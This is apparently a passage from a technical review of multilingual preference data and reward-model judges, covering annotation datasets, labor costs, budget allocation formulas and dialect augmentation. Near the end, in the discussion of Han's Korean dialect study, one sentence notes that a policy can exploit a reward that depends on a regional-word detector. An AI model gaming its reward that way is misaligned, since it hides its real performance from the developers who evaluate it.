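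For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, each with four replies in a local language, and picked a favorite reply to each. For most prompts, the researchers had prepared replies that leaned in opposite directions on one of two World Values Survey scales, which run from traditional to secular values and from concern with security ("survival") to concern with self-expression.

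People in every country spread out across both scales, but the 21 language models that answered the same prompts did not. In English, nearly all the models' replies were secular and favored self-expression, a range that covers only 41% of the human preferences. The models leaned less this way in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some shifted the other way in Hindi. When a model wrote four independent replies to a prompt, at least one was traditional only 15% of the time, and at least one was survival-oriented 30% of the time.

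To fix this, Zhang and colleagues ask one model for all four replies at once and instruct it to make them represent diverse values. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of reply makes another of the same kind less likely. This method raised the two shares to 60% and 53%, even though the instruction didn't name any of the values.

To test whether the difference matters for training, the researchers built three versions of a preference dataset. The replies came from one model answering independently, 21 models answering independently, or one model asked to express diverse values. GPT-4o then played an annotator who always favors one value, such as tradition, and the researchers tuned Llama models on its choices. Models tuned on independent replies beat the originals little more often than chance, while those tuned on deliberately varied replies won about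 70% to 90% of the time. Because GPT-4o also picked the winners, the experiment shows that the models could learn its preference from varied replies, but not that people who hold that value would be satisfied with the results.

The team then used this method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. About 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. In the first turn of each conversation, annotators chose among three deliberately varied replies and one ordinary reply from Llama. They also explained their choice for 44% of the comparisons. At least ten people labeled each of 2,582 prompts, so developers can see how opinion divides as well as which reply was most popular.

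### Smaller collections and a cheaper substitute

The multilingual part of *HelpSteer3-Preference* has 8,063 examples. Its prompts come from ChatGPT conversations that users shared online, so the language mix reflects usage: 30% are Chinese and 2%, or about 170, are Indonesian. Three to five fluent annotators compared each pair of responses on a scale from −3 to 3. The team kept the three closest labels and dropped the pair if even these differed by more than 2 points. The remaining labels agree closely, with a weighted kappa of 0.86, partly because of this filtering, which may also have removed questions on which native speakers' tastes differ.

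A reward model trained only on these examples scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, an English test, compared with 79.9% for one trained on the project's English data. The main difference was that longer answers misled it less. When the worse reply was also longer, its accuracy fell from 84.7% to 78.3%, while the English-trained model's fell from 84.6% to 59.8%. On a second English test, it scored lower than the English-trained model, 69.4% to 73.7%. Language may not have caused either result, because different companies managed the two groups of annotators, and the multilingual group gave more cautious verdicts.

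A small team can also collect preferences from native speakers in a single language. *INDOPREF* (Wiyono, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025) contains 522 Indonesian prompts. Native speakers wrote many of them and adapted others, mainly in mathematics and coding, from existing material. Five models answered each prompt, and two groups of native speakers graded the answers for relevance and fluency and picked a favorite. Agreement between the groups (alpha) was 0.97 for relevance and 0.86 for fluency.

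Wiyono and colleagues used the resulting 4,099 pairs to test judges rather than train them. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 74.3%. The English-only R3 14B scored 71.9%, ahead of GPT-4.1 at 69.8%, which fits the earlier results on Korean. Translation was the hardest category for most judges, with scores between 41% and 61%.

Guo and colleagues provide the best evidence that native speakers' preferences can beat a larger set of generic ones. They tuned models directly on native speakers' rankings of replies to cultural questions, without training a judge. On such questions, these models did better than models tuned on general preference data with 3 to 17 times as many examples, much of it translated from English. The datasets differ in topic as well as in the source of their labels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of native judgment. The gains also depended on what a model already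 knew. Gemma 2 9B improved from 5.33 to 5.84 out of 10 on Arab culture, while the weaker Mistral 7B improved only from 3.53 to 3.61 on Chinese culture.

*CAPO* (Pokharel, Tao and Agrawal, 2025) avoids new annotation by using existing records of translators' corrections to machine translations. Each record contains a source sentence, the raw output and the corrected version. CAPO treats the corrected version as the preferred reply and the raw output as the rejected reply. In one pair, the machine left the English word "turncoat" in a German sentence and the translator replaced it with *Verräter*. The team used 100 training pairs for each of eight languages, all translated from English.

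Such pairs are cheap to collect, and they target errors that native speakers notice. But a model trained on them learns only how to repair translations, not which advice is helpful or polite, and the preferred text may still contain traces of translation. Some pairs are also useless for training. In another German example in the paper, the preferred and rejected texts are identical, presumably because the translator had nothing to correct. Developers who use this method should remove such pairs.

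Pokharel and colleagues also changed the training loss by dropping the reference model and adding the ratio of the two replies' log-probabilities. Because log-probabilities are negative, this ratio shrinks when the model favors the preferred reply, although they describe it as a measure of confidence that grows. If the preferred reply has a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −50, the ratio is 0.8, and if the values are swapped, it is 1.25. The model tuned with this loss ranked the corrected translation first more often than one tuned with the standard method, by 16% on average, but that gain may have come from dropping the reference model. The result also doesn't show how these labels compare with native speakers' preferences.

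### What the labor costs

Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026) published their annotation costs in *CuBEs*, which few projects do. They asked five people in each of 12 countries whether an AI system had misbehaved in short scenarios set in their country, and paid them between $5 an hour in India and $15 in Germany and Canada. The main round produced 1,860 labels for $3,022.50. At the average rate of $9.75 an hour, that comes to 310 hours, or ten minutes per label.

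Ten minutes is also a reasonable guess for comparing two chatbot replies, since replies in MENLO average about 700 tokens each. At that pace, labeling 1,000 pairs three times each would take 500 hours.

| Country | Hourly rate | Labor for 1,000 triple-labeled pairs |
|---|---|---|
| India | $5 | $2,500 |
| Pakistan, Philippines | $6 | $3,000 |
| Egypt, Nigeria, Uganda | $7 | $3,500 |
| United Kingdom | $10 | $5,000 |
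| Australia, France, United States | $13 | $6,500 |
| Canada, Germany | $15 | $7,500 |

The cost is proportional to the time per label, so five-minute labels would halve it. At the average rate, 1,000 pairs in each of twenty languages would cost $97,500. That figure excludes recruitment, expert checks and false starts. Ayad and colleagues spent another $2,362.50 on two pilots, equal to 78% of the main round's cost.

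Researchers have some choice in the hourly rate they pay. Zhang and colleagues paid annotators, including some in India and Brazil, between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on country and education. At those rates, the same 1,000 pairs would cost between $14,000 and $45,000.

Grading several replies to each prompt produces more preference pairs for the same budget. Five graded replies make ten possible pairs, and Wiyono and colleagues got almost eight usable pairs per prompt this way. Because these pairs share a prompt and reuse the same few replies, they contain less information than the same number of separate pairs.

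### What native labels leave open

Native speakers disagree with one another. In Ayad and colleagues' scenarios, agreement between annotators from the same country averaged a weighted kappa of 0.28, ranging from 0.54 in Nigeria to 0.10 in France. Agreement in France was so low that five other French people could easily have produced a different verdict.

The usual practice of taking the majority of three labels hides disagreement within a country. Suppose 60% of a country prefers one reply and 40% the other. In a random sample of three annotators, most will prefer the minority's choice 35% of the time, and the judge will learn that choice as the country's preference. More labels make the majority easier to identify, but a judge trained on the majority's choice still applies one group's taste to everyone in the country. Reward models that predict the preferences of particular groups are meant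 to avoid this.

The result also depends on who does the labeling. Guo and colleagues had two main annotators for Arab culture. Wiyono and colleagues warn that their annotators came from a narrow part of Indonesian society. Several projects also select for people who know English. HelpSteer3's annotators justified their choices in English, and Ayad and colleagues worked entirely in English. People who know English well may be more educated, more urban or more used to American products than their neighbors. Zhang and colleagues did the most to correct for such differences, with subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity in all five countries, but these subsets cover only 2,215 people.

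Native speakers can lack the knowledge to judge a question in their language when it is about another region. *Learning to Route Languages for Multilingual Policy Optimization* (2026) combines 4,885 training examples from HelpSteer3 and CARE. Among the questions about regional knowledge, 13.1% are in a language that isn't local to the region. A French speaker in Lyon, for example, may be a poor judge of a French question about Vietnam. A project that recruits by language alone will therefore send some questions to people who don't know the region.

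Finally, the annotators mostly choose among replies they would not have written. American companies built all the models that answered MENLO's prompts, and American and French companies built those behind HelpSteer3. If every reply reads like an American advice column translated into Indonesian, annotators can only pick the least foreign one. Deliberately varying the replies helps, but the variety still depends on what the model treats as diverse. Asking native speakers to write some of the replies would widen the choice, and CARE includes human-written ones, but writing a good reply takes much longer than grading one.

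## Dividing an annotation budget among languages

A developer who can't afford a thousand native-speaker pairs in every language has to decide which languages get labels and how many.

### Two goals and two formulas

Suppose each language k has a weight wₖ, for how much its errors matter, and a cost cₖ per labeled pair. After nₖ pairs, the judge's error in that language is

errorₖ = aₖ · nₖ^(−α)

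Here aₖ is the difficulty of language k, and α sets how fast errors fall. With α = 0.5, halving the error takes four times as many pairs. "Error" means only the part that more labels can remove, since annotators' disagreements leave some error at any budget. The total cost, Σ cₖnₖ, must equal the budget.

One possible goal is to minimize the weighted error, Σ wₖaₖnₖ^(−α). At the best allocation, the last dollar buys the same improvement in every language, because otherwise the developer could gain by moving it. One more pair in language k lowers the weighted error by αwₖaₖnₖ^(−α−1), and a dollar buys 1/cₖ pairs, so

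αwₖaₖnₖ^(−α−1) / cₖ = λ

with the same λ for every language. Solving for nₖ gives

nₖ ∝ (wₖaₖ / cₖ)^(1/(1+α))

*Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge et al., 2021) derives this rule for the case where all labels cost the same. Statisticians have studied the same problem in survey sampling since at least 1934.

The developer may instead want the same error in every language. Setting aₖnₖ^(−α) to a common value gives

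nₖ ∝ aₖ^(1/α)

The weights and costs no longer appear in the allocation rule. An expensive language still gets all the pairs it needs, which leaves less money for the others and raises the error common to all languages.

The following example uses invented numbers, with α = 0.5 and a budget of $30,000.

| | Large language | Medium language | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of users (w) | 70% | 25% | 5% |
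| Cost per pair (c) | $6 | $3 | $4 |
| Difficulty (a) | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The weighted error is lowest when the numbers of pairs are in the ratio (0.7 × 2/6)^(2/3) to (0.25 × 3/3)^(2/3) to (0.05 × 5/4)^(2/3), or about 0.38 to 0.40 to 0.16. The languages have equal error when the ratio is 2² to 3² to 5², or 4 to 9 to 25. The next table scales both ratios to the budget and adds two simpler rules, with the resulting error in brackets.

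| Rule | Large | Medium | Small | Average error per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least weighted error | 2,777 (3.8%) | 2,908 (5.6%) | 1,154 (14.7%) | 4.8% |
| Same error everywhere | 795 (7.1%) | 1,788 (7.1%) | 4,967 (7.1%) | 7.1% |
| Same number of pairs | 2,308 (4.2%) | 2,308 (6.2%) | 2,308 (10.4%) | 5.0% |
| Pairs in proportion to users | 4,078 (3.1%) | 1,456 (7.9%) | 291 (29.3%) | 5.6% |

The small language gets more than four times as many pairs under the equal-error goal as under the weighted one. This halves its error but nearly doubles the large language's. The right goal depends on whose errors the developer cares about.

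Here, dividing pairs in proportion to users is worse than an even split, even for the average user, because the large language already has so many pairs that each extra one adds little. In a related result, Rolf and colleagues prove that if groups differ only in size, the allocation with the least overall error gives groups of below-average size a share of the data at least as large as their share of the population.

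Weights can also strike a compromise between counting users and counting languages. *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology* (Khanuja, Ruder and Talukdar, 2022) describes weights proportional to (number of speakers)^τ, where every speaker counts equally if τ = 1 and every language counts equally if τ = 0. In the example, minimizing the weighted error with τ = 0 would give the small language 3,307 pairs.

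The equal-error rule is much more sensitive to bad estimates than the weighted rule. If a developer overestimates a language's difficulty by a factor of two, the weighted rule at most doubles its pairs relative to the others, while the equal-error rule multiplies them by 4 if α is 0.5 and by 16 if α is 0.25. Rolf and colleagues fitted such curves to five datasets, including images and book reviews, and found exponents from 0.02 to 0.54. The exponents were unstable and sometimes differed between groups in the same dataset. A developer who wants equal errors may do better to buy labels in rounds and spend each round on the language with the highest current error. That requires test pairs, which also cost money. With 100 test pairs, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of almost 5 percentage points.

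### What a label is worth in another language

So far each language has learned only from its own labels, but a pooled judge can also use what it learns from the others. The simplest correction counts every pair from another language as a fraction t of a local one:

errorₖ = aₖ · (nₖ + t · pairs in other languages)^(−α)

With t = 0.2, the small language's 1,154 pairs under the weighted rule are worth 2,291, and its error falls from 14.7% to 10.4%.

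A fixed fraction misses the special value of a language's first labels. Rolf and colleagues analyze a linear model that all groups share except for a constant, which differs by group. Beyond unavoidable noise, a group's squared error is roughly proportional to

1/n_g + d/n

where n_g is the number of labels from that group, n is the total, and d is the number of shared features. Labels from any group reduce the second term, but only the group's own labels reduce the first.

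Suppose d is 50 and a developer has 4,000 labels for twenty languages. Twenty separate models with 200 labels each would each have an error of 1/200 + 50/200 = 0.255. A shared model trained on the same labels would have an error of 1/200 + 50/4,000 = 0.0175 in every language. Putting all 4,000 labels into one language would lower that language's error only to 0.0128, and the other nineteen would have no labels from which to learn their constants.

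Labels from any language improve the shared skill equally, but each language's own term falls fastest with its first labels, from 1 after one label to 0.04 after 25. This favors spreading the first labels across many languages.

The constant corresponds to a judge's score offset, which only direct grades or pairs that mix languages can reveal. The judge can still learn other local features, such as polite forms of address, from pairs in a single language.

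### Evidence from other tasks

Most of the evidence on dividing a budget concerns text classification and related tasks, such as finding names or answering questions, rather than preferences. These tasks usually have one correct answer, and the studies mostly used small models.

*Towards More Equitable Question Answering Systems* (Debnath, Rajabi and colleagues, 2021) compared three ways to divide 4,500 question-answering labels among languages. F1, a score out of 100 that penalizes both wrong and missing parts of an answer, averaged 72.3 outside English with all the labels in one language, 74.5 with the labels split among three, and 78.7 with 500 in every language. The even split also had the smallest gap between the best and worst languages, at 11.1 points, compared with 17.1 and 18.6 for the other two. Just 50 labels in a language raised its F1 by about 10 points on average over training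 in English alone.

Khanuja and colleagues tried to beat an even split at recognizing names in Indian languages, using a method close to the model above. They fitted a curve to every pairing of training and test language, then assigned labels step by step to whichever language had the largest predicted combined gain in a speaker-weighted score and in equality. The resulting split was close to even. It never beat an exactly even split by more than 0.3 points on the speaker-weighted score, and it did slightly worse with 1,000 labels. Those 1,000 labels spread over seven languages still beat 10,000 English labels by 3 to 6 points.

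When a language has no labels, a model has to learn from labels in other languages. *Budget-Xfer* (Idris, Eiselen and Mitra, 2026) tested this on Hausa, Yoruba and Swahili in 288 training runs, covering named entity recognition and sentiment classification. Training on five other languages gave a mean F1 of 0.572 (on a scale of 0 to 1), compared with 0.472 for training on the most similar language alone.

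That gap is weaker evidence for variety than it seems, because the single language often ran out of data and those runs used only 57% of their budget on average. In the one case where the single language had enough data, Swahili sentiment, it did best. The ways of choosing and mixing several languages scored between 0.558 and 0.581, with no significant differences between the main ones.

In *How Many Labels Does a Language Need?*, Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026) measured how the value of other languages' data changes as the number of local labels grows. Their 28 datasets cover news topics in 16 languages and sentiment in 12, mostly African. They trained a simple classifier on 25 or more local labels, with and without all the data from the other languages.

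| Local labels | Gain in news F1 from pooling |
|---|---|
| 25 | +0.20 |
| 50 | +0.14 |
| 100 | +0.09 |
| 200 | +0.05 |
| 400 | +0.03 |
| 800 | +0.004 |

In 12 of the 16 news languages, 25 local labels plus the pooled data did as well as 100 to 400 local labels alone, so pooling cut the number of local labels needed by a factor of 4 to 16. Pooling hurt performance in five of the languages at 400 labels and in nine at full size. For sentiment, the gain was only 0.08 at 25 labels and also disappeared by 800.

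Vangala and colleagues attribute the reversal to the classifier's use of one set of weights for all languages. The way other languages use a letter sequence is a helpful guess until there is enough data from the target language to learn how it uses that sequence. Their classifier had no pretraining, whereas a reward model starts from a network that already represents many languages, so the reversal for a judge could come at far more or far fewer than a few hundred labels.

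Spreading a budget across too many languages can also hurt performance. *No Optimal Language Set Exists for Multilingual Instruction Tuning* (2024) reports that, with a fixed budget, adding languages improved performance up to about 14 languages and lowered it after that. The best way to choose languages depended on the size of the model, and many of the differences were not significant.

Mixing in cheap machine-translated labels can also stretch a budget. Ahuja, Choudhury and Dandapat (2022), in *On the Economics of Multilingual Few-shot Learning*, modeled the trade-off for question answering in eight languages. In Swahili, even when a handmade label cost ten times as much as a translated one, the cheapest mix had about three handmade labels for every translated one. When a handmade label cost a hundred times as much, the cheapest mix had about twelve translated labels for every handmade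 one. Better translation since 2022 has probably shifted these ratios.

### The closest test on preferences

Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, held the amount of preference data fixed and varied the number of languages. They tuned Aya 23 8B on 50,000 prompts in English alone, in five languages, or in all 23 that it supports. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each tuned model's replies with the original model's. Ties were possible, so a win rate below 50% can still be an improvement.

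| Training data | Tuned directly on pairs | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| English, 50,000 | 43.3% | 46.4% |
| 5 languages, 10,000 each | 43.8% | 54.4% |
| 23 languages, about 2,200 each | 47.0% | 54.0% |

With reinforcement learning, all of the gain came from increasing the number of training languages from one to five. This also raised the average win rate in languages outside the training data from 46.3% with English alone to 54.9% with five languages.

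This supports spreading the budget across languages, but only indirectly for judges. Dang and colleagues trained a policy, with all preferences coming from an existing reward model. In the reinforcement learning runs, that model scored new replies during training, so the experiment divided prompts among languages rather than human labels. In the preference pairs, one reply was usually a translation from English, and it lost 91% of the time. The policy may therefore have learned mainly to avoid translationese.

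A developer building a judge could reasonably buy a few hundred preference pairs in every language, test the judge in each, and spend the rest of the budget according to the chosen goal. The starting number is a guess, because no study has measured how judges improve as they get more preference data from native speakers.

### Choosing which pairs to label

Active learning selects the examples that people label, usually those for which the model's predictions are least certain. Across languages, this could direct labels to where they are most needed without a formula for dividing the budget. *On Efficiently Acquiring Annotations for Multilingual Models* (Moniz, Patra and Gormley, 2022) tested it on product reviews in four languages. With randomly chosen examples, one shared model averaged 73.8% accuracy and four separate models averaged 67.7%. Active learning raised these figures to 74.0%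 and 69.3%, so sharing a model improved accuracy much more than choosing the examples did. In name recognition, active learning with the shared model shifted labeling toward Spanish and German, where the model lagged most.

No published study appears to have tested active learning on multilingual preference data, and results on general preference data conflict. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee et al., 2026) found that active learning had little or no advantage over random selection on two standard English datasets, and each training cycle took about 20 times as long. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider et al., 2026) reports matching or beating fixed ways of choosing replies with as little as a sixth of the labeled data. Oh and colleagues used AI judges as annotators, which makes labels cheap and the extra computing time hard to justify. If native speakers supply the labels, even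 a small reduction in the number needed could pay for the extra computing.

### Spreading a few labels over many pairs

In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) extend a small set of labels using a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while reading a text. They run both replies from each of up to 500 labeled pairs through the model and record the activations from its middle layers at the last token. A linear probe, a weighted sum turned into a probability, learns from these activations to tell preferred replies from rejected ones. The probe then labels about 50,000 new pairs by marking the reply with the higher probability as preferred, and the developer tunes a model on those pairs.

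When each method had 500 human labels, probe training beat tuning directly on the labels in four of five models. For Qwen3 14B, the probe-trained model won 47.0% of comparisons and lost 28.6%, but for Gemma 3 4B the two methods were nearly tied. Once direct tuning had 2,500 human labels, it won for all five models. Probe training is therefore most useful for languages that have a few hundred labels and are unlikely to get more.

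The probe's labels are noisy. On the dataset used for these comparisons, the probe was right 57% to 62% of the time, while human annotators agree only about 63% of the time. On preferences in seven other languages it was right 65% to 69% of the time, but all seven, including German, Chinese and Japanese, have plenty of text. In low-resource languages it was tested on sentiment, not preference. Most of those results were above 70%, but those for Amharic were 58% to 60%.

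A developer who wants to capture a local preference should try the probe on the pretrained model first. On PRISM, a collection of preferences from people in many countries, preferred and rejected replies had different average activations in the pretrained model, but the difference shrank or vanished after the usual preference tuning. Galatolo and Beloucif conclude that models tuned to one set of preferences are poor judges of another. The main training comparisons used English data and an AI judge, so it remains untested whether native speakers of a low-resource language would prefer the results.

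## Adding dialects and mixed-language text to the training data

A developer who can't buy more labels can reuse existing ones by rewriting the prompt or the replies in a labeled preference pair, either in a dialect or with words from a second language (code-switching). The developer keeps the original label and trains the judge on both versions. This works only if the better reply is still better after the rewriting.

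Judges have trouble with dialects even in English. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, rewrote 1,843 RewardBench pairs in African American Language (AAL, also called AAVE or AAE), which many Black people in the United States and Canada speak. All 17 reward models they tested were less accurate on the rewritten pairs, by about 4 percentage points on average.

### One pair worked through

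One of those models preferred a refusal when a prompt in mainstream English asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, but it preferred the reply that gave a PIN when the prompt and replies were in AAL. The table adapts this example with invented replies.

| | Mainstream English | AAL |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | What is my partner's iPhone PIN? | What my partner iPhone PIN? |
| Preferred reply | That PIN is private, so I can't help with it. | That PIN private, so I can't help with it. |
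| Rejected reply | The PIN is probably 1234. | The PIN probably 1234. |

The refusal is better in both columns, so the same label applies to both. It would also apply to a mixed Spanish and English prompt such as "¿Cuál es el PIN del iPhone de mi partner?"

Training a reward model on preference pairs in both mainstream English and African American Language (AAL) can fix errors in how it ranks AAL replies. But if both replies in every pair are in the same variety, training can't correct a model that scores one variety consistently higher than the other, because that difference cancels out when the two scores are compared. To remove it, some pairs have to compare an AAL reply with a mainstream English one.

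Suppose the judge scores the refusal 2 points higher than the other reply on content and adds δ points to any reply in AAL. The loss is −log σ(2 + δ) if only the refusal is in AAL, and −log σ(2 − δ) if only the other reply is.

| Replies in the training pair | Loss with no offset (δ = 0) | Loss with a 1-point AAL penalty (δ = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Both in the same variety | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Only the rejected reply in AAL | 0.13 | 0.05 |
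| Only the preferred reply in AAL | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Equal numbers of the two one-sided kinds | 0.13 | 0.18 |

If a developer rewrites only the rejected replies in AAL, as in the second row, the judge learns to penalize AAL. The loss keeps falling as the penalty grows, and the judge can rank these pairs correctly without considering the replies' content. Rewriting only the preferred replies trains it to favor AAL. With equal numbers of both, the average loss is lowest when the AAL offset δ is 0. A consistency penalty, which directly compares the scores of a reply's two versions, can also remove the offset.

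One-sided pairs can also arise by accident. In the original example, the rejected reply was "1234", which no grammar rule can change, so a program that rewrites both replies alters only the refusal. The rules also have more places to apply in longer replies. A developer should count the changes in preferred and rejected replies and balance them across the dataset.

*Dialect-robust Evaluation of Generated Text* (Sun, Sellam and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes dialect robustness, where the same content gets the same score in any dialect, from dialect awareness, where the requested dialect scores highest. A judge needs dialect awareness to detect that a system replied in European Portuguese when the user wanted Brazilian, so a score offset of zero between dialects is not always the right target.

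The reward models that Mire and colleagues tested preferred replies in mainstream English even when the prompt was in African American Language (AAL). The original labels don't show whether AAL speakers would share that preference, because annotators chose between two mainstream replies. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers rated an AAL chatbot as less desirable than a mainstream one. A developer who wants the judge to favor one variety needs new labels from people who speak it.

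### Three ways to rewrite

Grammar rules cost little to use and are easy to inspect. Mire and colleagues rewrote replies in African American Language (AAL) using ten rules for grammar, such as dropping "is", and ten for spellings that reflect pronunciation. Three AAL speakers had checked the grammar rules and found each one at least 91.4% accurate. At 91.4% accuracy, a reply with five independent changes has only a 64% chance of containing no mistake. AAL-speaking linguistics students rated the spelling rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but 3.01 for naturalness. One of the rewritten replies in the paper contains "uploat" for "upload".

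Rewriting text by rule can also invalidate its label. Mire and colleagues removed programming examples because a rewritten keyword can break the code. Prompts that ask for proofreading, formal English or a translation are also unsuitable, because a reply in dialect may no longer be what the user asked for.

Dialect rules drawn from speech may not suit written replies. Han (2026), in *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery*, applied Korean dialect rules taken from conversations to written prose, where they changed words only 22% to 62% as often as in real dialect. In a small trial, asking for more colloquial source text doubled the rate, but the models trained on the result hardly improved.

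A language model can take context into account when it rewrites a reply, but it may also correct a weak reply, which would make the label wrong. To prevent this, Yin (2026), in *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, told GPT-4.1 mini to preserve every error when it translated test pairs. A model may also return to the standard language. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that six open models were more likely to continue AAL text in mainstream English than in AAL.

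*Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026) found that native speakers judged mixed-language text more natural when the non-English language supplied the grammar, but models did better on tasks when English supplied it. A developer who chooses a rewriting method only by test accuracy may therefore end up with less natural text.

Human speakers can write the most natural versions, but hiring them costs the most. A cheaper approach is to take text people have already written in the dialect or mixture and translate it into the standard language. *Conditioning LLMs to Generate Code-Switched Text* (2025) did this with natural English-Spanish sentences, then trained models to turn the English versions back into mixed text. Human evaluators ranked these models' output above GPT-4o's. When the models rewrite new pairs, their mistakes can still enter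 the training data.

### Whole sentences and single words

Reward models penalize dialect less uniformly than the drop in accuracy suggests. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, gave ten reward models reasoning questions in mainstream English and AAL, with the same correct answer after both versions. Five models scored the answer significantly higher after the mainstream question, three scored it significantly higher after the AAL question, and two showed no significant difference. On average, the models favored mainstream English for programming problems and AAL for logic and planning.

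These gaps may matter less in training than the errors Mire and colleagues found. Only the question changed, so if that shifted the scores of all replies to it equally, the shift would cancel when those replies are compared, as a score offset does among replies in one language.

Yang also scored single tokens as complete replies to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever. Tokens found only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored 0.55 points higher on average than tokens found only in the mainstream texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". The two lists also differ in meaning, which may explain some of the gap.

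Still, the result counts against the idea that reward models simply penalize dialect words. The problems appear when a model processes those words in context, so mainstream sentences with a few dialect words added would probably be poor training data. This is an inference, since Yang did not train any models.

### When a judge reads two languages at once

In Yin's experiment, four small commercial judges compared 419 pairs of replies in English, Chinese and a mixture of the two. All four were most accurate in English and were 2 to 6 points less accurate on the mixture. Changing from English to Chinese or to the mixture altered 10.7% to 14.4% of their verdicts.

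No bilingual person checked the translations, so some of the verdicts may have changed because the translations altered the content. But after Yin removed 19 suspicious items, 9.1% to 13.8% of the verdicts still changed.

When the judges compared a good English answer with its Chinese translation, they called a tie in 82% to 98% of cases and chose the Chinese version more often in the rest, so they didn't show a general preference for English. For these judges, correcting ranking errors matters more than removing a bonus for English.

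Mixed text also made the judges more sensitive to the order of the replies. Swapping the order changed 12.1% of verdicts in English and 18.1% in mixed text. The increase was largest for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 10.3% to 22.2%. A developer training a pairwise judge on mixed-language pairs should therefore include each pair in both orders.

### What training has changed so far

No one appears to have published an experiment in which they trained a reward model or AI judge on dialect or mixed-language preference pairs and measured how its rankings changed. The closest evidence comes from a model that rates tweets.

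Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, used 2,019 AAL tweets with mainstream versions written by crowdworkers. They had Llama 3.1 8B rate both versions from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, such as intelligence and rudeness, and then fine-tuned it to give both the score it had originally given the mainstream version.

After fine-tuning, when the model rated tweets one at a time, the average gap between the varieties shrank for half the traits and grew for others. When it rated both versions side by side, the results were mixed, perhaps because the training used only single ratings. Before fine-tuning, showing the versions side by side had generally widened the gap in all three models tested, so a pairwise judge probably needs training examples that compare the two varieties directly. Rating the traits of a tweet is also a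 different task from deciding which reply is more helpful.

Researchers have also used dialect text to train metrics that learn to score translations. Sun and colleagues first trained a model to recognize whether a web sentence matched a language or region tag, such as Indian English, and then trained it on human ratings of translations. The first step made the metric more robust to dialect without reducing its agreement with human ratings. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Machine Translation Metrics on Dialects Without Standard Orthography* (2023) tested a similar step with Swiss German web text, as well as adding random spelling noise. These changes made the metrics more robust but left much room for improvement. Both projects used unlabeled dialect text, so a developer could try the same with a judge's base model without rewriting any pairs.

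Experiments show that general language models can learn to handle dialects and mixed-language text, but not that they can judge such text. In *Lost in the Mix* (2025), replacing English nouns with foreign ones cut Llama 8B's accuracy by up to 11 points, and fine-tuning on mixed-language text recovered part of the loss. However, more training data may not be the most effective remedy. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* shifted models' dialect preference more by adjusting their internal activations than by fine-tuning small adapters.

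### The charge of caricature

One objection to synthetic dialect is that it's a caricature. The rules that generate it may combine features that no speaker would combine, or use them too often. A judge trained on the result might learn the patterns these rules produce and remain just as inaccurate with real speakers.

Mire and colleagues' results lend some support to this objection. All 17 reward models scored the rule-made AAL replies lower than the mainstream originals. On human-written AAL, mostly tweets, only six models significantly favored the mainstream versions, while nine favored AAL and two showed no significant preference. Some of the penalty on the rule-made text may therefore be due to unnatural writing. But the human texts also had no prompts and looked unlike chatbot replies, so comparing the two sets doesn't isolate the effect of the rules.

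Han tested synthetic dialect data by training one model on 8,600 real Korean dialect examples and another on 26,600 synthetic ones. In turning dialect into standard Korean, the synthetic data produced 64% of the real data's improvement, measured by overlapping characters. Exact matches rose from 2.2% without training to 11.6% with synthetic data and 24.7% with real data, so by that measure the synthetic data produced only 42% of the improvement. In writing dialect, it produced 72% of the real data's improvement when Han compared the output with human-written sentences.

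When Han counted regional words instead, synthetic data seemed to match the right region better than real data, with an improvement 119% as large. But the rewriting rules could produce every word on the scoring list. Han then withheld a fifth of the words from the rules and scored new models only on those words. The synthetic data's gain in dialect wording fell from 92% to 8% of the real data's gain, while comprehension and the comparison with human-written sentences did not get worse. A policy can exploit the same weakness if its reward depends on a detector for such words.

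The best reply to the objection is to train on synthetic pairs and test on human-written ones. If a judge improves only on text produced by the same rewriting rules as its training data, it has mostly learned those rules. But human-written tests can also be unrepresentative. The tweets in Kondapally and colleagues' study came from a collection that kept only those identified as AAL with 99.9% confidence, which probably favors the most obvious examples of the dialect.

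Existing collections of tweets also lack the two replies and the label that a preference test needs, so speakers would have to write new pairs. Suppose that changing the dialect flips a judge's verdict on 12% of pairs, about the rate Yin found for changes of language. A test would then need about 600 pairs, each written in both dialects, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point drop in accuracy. At $13 an hour and ten minutes per label, three labels for each pair would cost $3,900, plus the cost of writing the pairs.

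## Translating replies into English before judging them

The remedies described so far change the judge's structure or training data. A developer can also leave the judge unchanged and translate replies into English before it reads them, since most judges do best in English.

### The pipeline and its cheaper variants

A translation model first turns a Swahili prompt and its reply into English. An English judge then scores the translated reply as an answer to the translated prompt. The pipeline attaches the score to the original reply, so the policy still trains on Swahili text.

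Translating replies into English removes any score offset the judge has for Swahili, because the judge never sees Swahili. But translation can add an offset of its own. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) compared a judge's scores for how far models' answers endorsed limits on human rights, in the original language and in English translation. The scores agreed closely for well-resourced languages, but for Zulu, translation shifted them toward endorsement and made them more extreme. Some judges also favor translated text, which matters when translated replies are compared with replies written in English.

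Some variants leave the reply in Swahili and put only the instructions, the rubric or the judge's reasoning in English. They need no separate translator, and the judge still receives the original wording.

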